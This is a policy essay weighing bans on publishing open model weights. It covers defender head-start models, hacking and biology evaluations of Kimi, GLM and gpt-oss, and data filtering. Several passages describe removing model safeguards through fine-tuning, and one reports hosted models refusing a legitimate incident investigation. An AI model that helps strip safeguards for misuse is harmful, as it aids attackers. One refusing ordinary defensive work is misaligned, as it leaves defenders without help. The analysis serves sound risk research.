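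*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) presents a related model of software security, in which hackers choose which systems to examine and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Only hackers who expect a large reward bother with a closed system. At any given level of skill, these hackers more often want to exploit a flaw than to report it, so malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find the flaws in closed systems. The argument concerns software that someone can repair, and it does not carry over directly to weights. But it shares Commey's central idea that a barrier selects for the people most determined to get past it, who are not always the people one would choose to admit.

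### A head start for defenders

Developers can give a model to selected defenders before publishing it, rather than publishing at once or never. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this as a race to find a software flaw. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to detect it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. A laboratory decides when each side gets its newest model.

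The paper estimates how quickly five successive models would let each side complete these steps. By its figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker would need about seven weeks on average to have an exploit ready, and a defender about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly twelve weeks, and the defender usually finishes first.

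When the attacker and the defender both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes. When only the defender has Mythos Preview, the frequency is 0.26. Releasing a model to defenders early was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the pair of models, and the best head start for Mythos Preview was about 168 days.

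This result is a problem for the signatories of the July 2026 letter, who argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In this game equal models are not enough, because defence takes more steps. But the attacker never has the new model while the defender lacks it, which is the situation the signatories feared. The game also does not distinguish general access through a hosted service from publication of the weights, so it supports delay more clearly than a ban on publishing.

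The inputs are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues used five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to convert test results into estimated weekly success rates. The length of the head start depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory. The researchers had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the middle.

They also assume that attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start. Commey drops this assumption. If the chosen defenders put protection in place at a rate *μ*, the chance that they do so before adversaries find a substitute and before a public release at time *τ* is

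*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a 168-day head start works about 58% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and adversaries are fast (4), a full year works only about 11% of the time, and a longer head start would barely help because the maximum is one in nine. Even a permanent ban would usually fail at these rates, because adversaries would usually have a substitute before the defenders' protection was ready.

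### How the four policies rank

Commey then combines access, misuse and other effects and compares four policies. *Controlled access*, the closest match to a ban on publishing, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a service or by permission. A *defender-first window* gives the model to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. *Safeguarded open weights* means publishing at once with safeguards, and *minimally restricted open weights* means publishing with hardly any.

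At the baseline, the defender-first window has the highest welfare score, at −1.067. Publishing at once with safeguards comes second at −1.112, controlled access is third at −1.459, and publishing with hardly any safeguards is last at −1.955. The units have no natural meaning, so only the order and the relative gaps matter. The first two are nearly tied. The best window length is 1.72 years, but Commey considered only windows of up to two years, and he warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

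To test how much the ranking depends on his choices, he varied thirteen inputs at once and compared the policies at 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

The 18.3% figure depends on the ranges Commey chose, so it is not the probability that keeping weights private is right. He spread the combinations evenly through those ranges without evidence that a combination in one part is as likely as one in another. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges, and rose to 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

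His formulas help explain the shift. With everything else at the baseline, controlled access is the best option only if the cost of opportunistic misuse exceeds about 1.43, more than twice the baseline of 0.62. The main set of ranges stops at 1.40, while the wide set goes up to 1.80. Within the main set, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. How quickly adversaries find substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter of that range and 12.9% in the fastest.

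Two other assumptions carry much of the weight:

- **The general benefits of openness.** Commey assumes that publishing weights brings gains in privacy, competition and local control, quite apart from security. If these gains were no larger than under controlled access, and nothing else in the baseline changed, controlled access would come first, at −1.46 against about −1.57 for the best defender-first window. So the baseline case for release depends on those wider benefits as well as on delays to defenders.
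- **Defensive reach.** This is how widely defenders take part. Commey sets it at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1.00 once the weights are public. As he raised the amount of protection that wider participation produces, the share of combinations favouring safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4%. If the extra defenders download a model and never fix anything, this advantage disappears.

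Commey models the irreversible harm that worries supporters of a ban as a one-time loss, which he sets at 0.38 for safeguarded release. With the other baseline values unchanged, raising it to about 0.73 would put controlled access ahead of immediate safeguarded release, but his main range stops at 0.65. Someone who thinks published weights could contribute to a catastrophe would choose a much higher number, and nothing in the model shows that such a number is wrong.

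### One rule for a varied class

Commey ranks policies for one model at a time, whereas a class-wide ban applies one policy to many models. His formulas can show how much is lost by using one policy for the whole class. The table compares four hypothetical models in the same class, using his baseline and changing only the cost of opportunistic misuse. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Cost of misuse | Controlled access | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights | Minimally restricted weights |
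|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.40 | No gain from waiting | −0.55 | −0.47 |
| 0.30 | −1.42 | No gain from waiting | −0.76 | −1.04 |
| 0.62 (baseline) | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.96 |
| 1.60 | −1.57 | −1.65 | −2.18 | −4.76 |

Each model has a different best policy, and choosing the best one for each gives a total of −3.87. Applying a single policy to all four gives −4.60 for safeguarded release and −5.85 for controlled access. Publishing all four with minimal restrictions is worst, at about −8.2, so a blanket rule in favour of openness can do more damage than a ban.

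This invented class contains one very risky model out of four. If it contained four models like the one in the last row and one like each of the others, controlled access for all of them would be better than safeguarded release for all of them. Choosing a policy for each model would still be better than either, provided that someone could tell the models apart cheaply and reliably.

A class-wide ban also differs from a single developer's decision because it can change the supply of substitutes. The rate *λ* is the sum of the rates for each route, such as theft, distillation and rival releases. When one company withholds a model, its competitors may publish something similar a few months later. A ban that binds all of them closes the rival-release route, which no company can do alone. Calculations about individual releases leave out this advantage of a broad rule.

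Whether a ban helps depends on who was using the route it closes. Suppose that rival releases contribute 0.50 to each rate in Commey's baseline. Without them, the adversaries' rate falls from 0.95 to 0.45 and the defenders' from 0.70 to 0.20. The average wait grows from about one year to 2.2 years for adversaries, and from 1.4 years to five for defenders. In this case, the ban delays defenders far more than the adversaries it was aimed at. If most defenders could instead buy access to a good hosted model, while adversaries relied on free downloads, the ban would delay adversaries more.

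If the rival releases come from a country the ban does not cover, both rates stay the same. If the law also forbids domestic use of those models, it lowers the rate only for people who obey it.

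## Tests of how much risk differs between open-weight releases

Commey's formulas take the harm from misuse as given. For real models, someone has to estimate that harm and how much it varies among the models a single ban would cover. Most of the public evidence is about hacking, which evaluators can test safely by letting a model attack a simulated network. A smaller part is about biology.

### Measuring marginal risk

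Nobody can observe the harm from a model before its release. Evaluators instead measure how well it performs tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as breaking into a server or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. To estimate marginal risk, they need three things:

- a version of the model altered as a hostile user might alter it, so that it no longer refuses and performs the dangerous task as well as possible
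- the scores, on the same tasks, of models that people can already get
- a judgement about which of those models an attacker could really use instead

Suppose an altered version of a newly released open-weight model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the best model already available for download solves 38%, and the best closed model solves 70%. The release adds only two points to what anyone can do in private. The closed model's 70% matters less because its developer controls access to it. If the best downloadable model had solved 10%, the same release would have added 30 points, so marginal risk depends on when a model is released as well as on the model itself.

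### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this method before it published gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger model, imagining an adversary with technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The company made a version that refused almost nothing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

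They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model came close. Its clearest lead was on questions that scientists with doctorates wrote about faults in laboratory procedures they had used. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests and found the altered gpt-oss about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

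The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and in the simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. Most of its failures came from managing time poorly, using tools clumsily and stopping too early, and training on hacking problems did not fix these faults.

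OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company published the weights. The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same hostile training. But a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model, since the researchers used little training data and simple tools, and did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own product.

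Wallace and colleagues point to a deeper problem with marginal risk. A series of releases can together reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little. If five companies publish equally capable models in the same month, each release adds almost nothing given the other four, and a reviewer who looked only at marginal risk would approve all five. Supporters of a class-wide ban can fairly ask for a comparison with a world in which none of the five appeared, but that comparison helps their case only if the ban would stop all five.

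### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight needed a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

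On the separate tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons. In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The newer estimate covers only hacking, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range, four to eight months, for general ability.

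The estimate describes the best open models, and others trail further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far in the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The difference in danger that a gap of a few months represents also varies. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, so a gap of a few months at that point meant a large difference in ability.

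A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed the difference. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages. CAISI (2026) reported the results for the two Chinese models, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading American ones.

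| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models (closed) | 76% | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the best closed models. CAISI took this as evidence that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to attack.

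### Three models from one company

A ban on Chinese weights would cover three models Moonshot released within a year, but they added very different amounts to what people could already download. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the tests described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for which the security company Irregular ran K3 on its own hardware. K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole challenge. Neither model produced a confirmed result in Irregular's hardest tests, which involve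 finding new flaws in real software.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3 solved 33.3%. The two models are about the same size, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer one as K3 with much more training. A rule based on parameter count, like the threshold in China's draft, would put both in the same class.

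AISI has since compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two closed models that the US government briefly put behind a licence requirement in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. These defences included real-time antivirus, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, which also gives the scores. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too small a difference to show which is more capable. K3.1 Pro succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network.

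Mythos 5 had appeared about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. But open models had become much more capable. In July, an evaluator could reasonably have said that the best open models were far less capable than the ones that had alarmed governments in the spring. In December, that was not true of K3.1 Pro, though it was still true of most other models on Hugging Face.

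### Size and hardware

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Beyond the Binary* that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. They treat size as an imperfect guide to ability, but conclude that models this different should not share a single "open-weight" category.

Size also determines who can run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes, almost ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. By the same calculation, the smaller gpt-oss model needs about 10 gigabytes and fits on that laptop. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it processes, which makes it faster, but the computers running it still have to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory.

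A large model can therefore do more harm, but fewer people can misuse it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and altering these models takes expensive hardware and expertise. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. If they are right, a ban on the largest models would target the people it is least able to stop, because well-resourced adversaries find substitutes fastest in Commey's model.

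However, people do not have to own the hardware. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro in AISI's December test cost about $42 to run. In AISI's earlier tests, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developer's advertised prices, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Even a very large model can therefore be cheap to use. A criminal can rent hardware by the hour or buy access from a hosting provider, though both routes give the authorities more chances to intervene than a model on a private laptop does.

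Almost anyone can run a small model unobserved, including the opportunists who gain most from publication in Commey's model, but today's small models offer them much less help than large ones do. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025, though, that even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. A size limit that exempts laptop models is reasonable while they remain weak, but someone would have to keep checking that they do.

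### What developers can remove before release

Two models of the same size and general ability may deserve different treatment if developers can make one less dangerous before publishing it. The main method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This may prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge, whereas training it to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in place.

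The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million word fragments of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or retrieved through a search tool. The experiment also used small models, so it did not establish that filtering works equally well at the size of Kimi K3.

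OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two models performed about equally well in biology. Half the text still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so a partial cut may achieve little.

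Moonshot tried to reduce its model's hacking ability by removing some of the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. The released model solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security data left in.

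The unfiltered version scored 57 points above K3's 33.3%, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. AISI's evaluators tested the filtered version of K3.1 Pro and found it level with Mythos 5. Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who understands how software works can get far in hacking without having read about attacks, whereas the danger in biology depends more on particular facts.

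Even so, the cut changed K3.1 Pro's marginal risk. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. The released K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot's aim limits how much risk one release adds, but it lets open models become more dangerous as fast as closed ones do.

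AE Studio, an American software company, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, research connected with Anthropic. They trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in designated parameters, then deleted those parameters. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did when a common method had been used to suppress it in a finished model. The method also worked better than filtering the training data when some of the biology text was mislabelled. The experiment is only a first step, but if the approach works for large models, a developer could keep the full version for vetted customers and publish a version without the dangerous knowledge.

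Developers can also delay releasing weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A class-wide ban would remove the incentive for all these efforts, because a developer that filtered its data carefully would face the same ban as one that did nothing.

### How long the differences last

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes little difference to how risky its release is. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse such requests, and its own researchers brought the refusal rate close to zero without making the model less capable. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found removing safeguards quick and easy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared online after gpt-oss was released. People who would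 never have bothered to remove the safeguards themselves can download one of these copies, which weakens Commey's case that removable safeguards deter opportunists.

Open-weight models often have few effective safeguards to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning can wear safeguards away even when nobody intends it to. A reviewer comparing two open-weight models should therefore mostly ignore their refusals and look at what each can do after it has been modified. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still count in a model's favour, because the modified model may lack that knowledge too.

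Differences in ability are larger but do not last long either. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a moving target. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Each of these releases raised the baseline for the next, so a model that would have added much risk in June may add little by December. A review that blocks it in June and allows it in December would be consistent, but would delay access by only six months.

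Tests at release can also miss what a model will later be able to do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it compared in July, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. Results from two Kimi models suggest a much larger error. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed no attacks on ExploitBench. About three months later, after further training by Moonshot, the same base model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own test, or 90.5% without the cuts. The two tests differ, and few others could have afforded the extra training. But K3's weights had been public since the summer, and a well-funded group could start from them without accepting Moonshot's cuts.

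Tse and colleagues respond by asking developers of open models to begin safety evaluations at lower levels of ability than developers of closed models would, which leaves a margin for later improvement. They apply this only to models near the frontier and want to leave other open models alone. A model as small as SmolLM2 would be approved under almost any plausible margin. The largest models might need a margin so wide that the reviewer would refuse most of them, in which case a careful review would often have the same result as a ban.

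## Uses of published weights that hosted access can or cannot replace

Besides offering hosted access, a developer that keeps its weights private can give approved researchers deeper access through a programme, or sell licensed copies that run on a customer's machines under a contract that forbids passing them on. How well any of these replaces publication depends on what the user needs the weights for.

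### Inspecting a model's internals

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which scientific conclusions a closed model can support. They judge that a closed model is enough to show that some behaviour is possible, or to propose solutions that someone can check. It can be used for measuring and comparing models only in principle, and it can't be used for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the values it computes between input and output. Even published weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code.

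Hosted access allows some research on how models change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of its closed GPT-3.5 Turbo model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. However, they could not look inside the model to see what had changed.

Hosted access is limited by what companies choose to offer. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service that lets researchers inspect and alter the intermediate values of a model running on remote hardware. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes similar access for outside evaluators of closed models, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Someone who can see enough of a model's intermediate values may be able to reconstruct part of it, so developers have a security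 reason to admit few people.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* suggests restricted downloads for researchers with credentials, an arrangement that biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already use. If the ban exempted such a scheme, approved researchers would lose almost nothing. But someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a developer running its own programme could turn away its critics.

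### Repeating an experiment

To repeat an experiment exactly, a researcher needs the same version of the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one version that the provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the provider had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these providers had been shut down.

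A downloaded model stays available and unchanged as long as someone keeps a copy, although different hardware and software can alter its results. Hosted providers could offer nearly the same thing by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available for some years. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did both and gave assurances users could trust. A provider could also deposit retired weights with a scientific archive.

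Researchers are partly responsible for the problem. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. Many scientists also accept the risk of using closed models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44% of papers relying on a single model family in 2026 used an open-weight family, so most still used a closed one.

### Private data and places without a connection

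In March 2025, the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened an AI service for its staff. It runs Meta's Llama 3.2 90B on a server in the hospital with a single AI chip, so patient data doesn't have to leave the building. Two months later, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed the 322 registered users and received 91 complete replies (*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, 2026). Of the respondents, 44% said the service saved them at least half an hour a week, and 37% criticised the quality of its answers, which sometimes included invented references.

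The survey shows that a hospital can use one server to run a model its staff find useful. It included no comparison with a hosted model, and users estimated their own savings, so it does not show that a hosted model would have been less useful to them. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label-Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.3 Chat.

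Cloud companies sell several arrangements to customers who cannot send data to an ordinary hosted service. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe three:

- The cloud company runs the service, but the customer can hold the encryption keys and withdraw access.
- A local company runs it with the cloud company's technology, as the French firm S3NS does with Google's.
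- The whole system sits in the customer's own secure building, cut off from the provider's network and sometimes from the internet.

A licensed copy of a closed model running on a disconnected system would give a hospital most of what Magdeburg has. It would probably cost more, and the hospital could not inspect the model or adapt it freely. Most buyers of disconnected systems have been defence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A health ministry could negotiate such a contract more easily than a small clinic.

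Other users need a model that runs on the device. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait for a distant server or stop working when the connection fails. A closed model could also meet this need, since a drone maker can buy a license to install one, but a hobbyist or a small rescue charity might find no one willing to sell them a license.

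### National languages and dependence on foreign providers

Many governments adapt published models to their own languages. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks such projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted about 63 government-backed model projects by June 2026. Of the 25 that disclosed their base model, 14 had used Meta's Llama. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez 2026) lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT among the Llama-based projects. In the January 2026 data, 43 of 50 projects had released their own weights or promised to. Countries that adopted a broad ban would therefore have to stop their own releases too.

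One alternative is to train a model from scratch. A group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom did so with A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters. The main training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 advanced Nvidia chips, or roughly two million chip-hours. CNAS counted 21 projects that train their own models, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. It attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign suppliers in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). So a ban would not end national models in countries that can pay for the chips and engineers.

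A government can also ask a closed developer to adapt its model. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 partnerships under OpenAI's programme for governments, which offers to tailor the company's models to local languages and needs. Iceland supplied data to help preserve its language. If a government only wants a good chatbot in its own language, this may work better than fine-tuning an older open model. But the government cannot inspect or retrain the model independently, and it depends on the company's continued cooperation and on American policy. Smaller communities may not get an offer. A 2024 US government review, NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, noted that large AI companies may see too little profit in serving them.

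Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions would deepen dependence most in countries with little computing infrastructure. He cites 2024 research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models usually need. Elsewhere, a public agency can send its data abroad to a hosted model, or download a small model and run it on ordinary servers. A ban on publishing weights would stop the agency from downloading newer models.

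One objection is that hosted access has become very cheap. Gomes replies that a low price does not let a government adapt a model to its own institutions and laws, and that the government's data still pass through a foreign company. This is a good argument that hosted access leaves governments dependent on the provider. His broader claim, that restrictions would drive users to unsupervised channels, rests mainly on evidence of chip smuggling and of employees using forbidden chatbots, neither of which involved a ban on weights. Agencies limited to ordinary servers cannot run the largest models, so they would lose little directly from a ban on publishing only those models' weights.

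### Cyber defence

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, hosted models blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

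A provider could relax its safeguards for defenders it has vetted. This would have prevented the blocked requests, but the data would still have left the company unless the provider had also supplied a licensed copy of the model. Vetting also takes time, and a company under attack has little. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, and does not present the episode as a reason to remove safeguards from hosted models. Large security firms could probably arrange special access in advance, but the volunteers who maintain widely used software might not know they need it until an attack has begun.

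### Which uses would end and which would cost more

The table covers the case where a ban stops new releases everywhere. If foreign developers kept publishing weights, people who could legally use those models would lose less.

| What the user needs | Closest replacement | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Remote inspection or a restricted download | Continues for approved researchers and ends for others |
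| An unchanging version | Guaranteed hosted versions or an archive | Ends for new models unless providers change their terms |
| Private or offline use | A licensed copy | Costs more, and ends for buyers too small to get a contract |
| A model in a national language | Customisation by a closed developer, or training from nothing | Continues in some form, but independent control becomes expensive |
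| Help during a cyberattack | Hosted access with relaxed safeguards | Continues for defenders approved beforehand |

A well-funded organisation could keep most of these uses if a developer were willing to serve it. But no substitute lets people use and modify a model without asking anyone. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these are probably minor variants, so the totals are a poor measure of their value. Still, no licensing department could negotiate separately with everyone running hundreds of thousands of experiments, and most of those people could not have known beforehand whether their idea was worth negotiating a contract for.

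### How quickly existing copies would age

A ban on publishing would leave existing copies in place. Magdeburg could keep running Llama, and scientists could repeat experiments on models they had saved. A ban on use could stop both for people who obey it.

But the copies would fall behind. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Scientific use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019, but after 18 months for those released in 2023. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak also shrank by about 23% with each later release year. A model's release date mattered more than whether it was open.

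These figures probably overstate how quickly a ban would do harm. Scientists may drop a model that still works because a better one has appeared, and they keep some models for a long time. In 14 of the 20 countries and regions that contributed most to the papers Dong and colleagues studied, scientists still used small language models of the kind that became popular in 2018 more than any newer type, even after ChatGPT appeared.

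The gap with closed models would still grow. If all new open releases stopped and closed models kept improving, after two years the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found in hacking would be about two and a half years. Owners of existing copies could narrow the gap with further training, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, but few could afford that for a model of this size.

How much the gap matters depends on the work. It makes no difference to someone repeating an experiment from 2025. A hospital summarising routine letters might not notice the gap for years. A security team could need a better model within months, because attackers may be using newer ones.

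### Sparing models below the frontier

Supporters of a ban can reply that it needs to cover only the most capable models, because most beneficial uses do not require them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

The evidence on research and national models largely supports this reply. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. According to CNAS, about two thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion. Even training A.X K1, which has 33 billion active parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens would take only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold. Smaller models can also do useful work with confidential material. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss national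 model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

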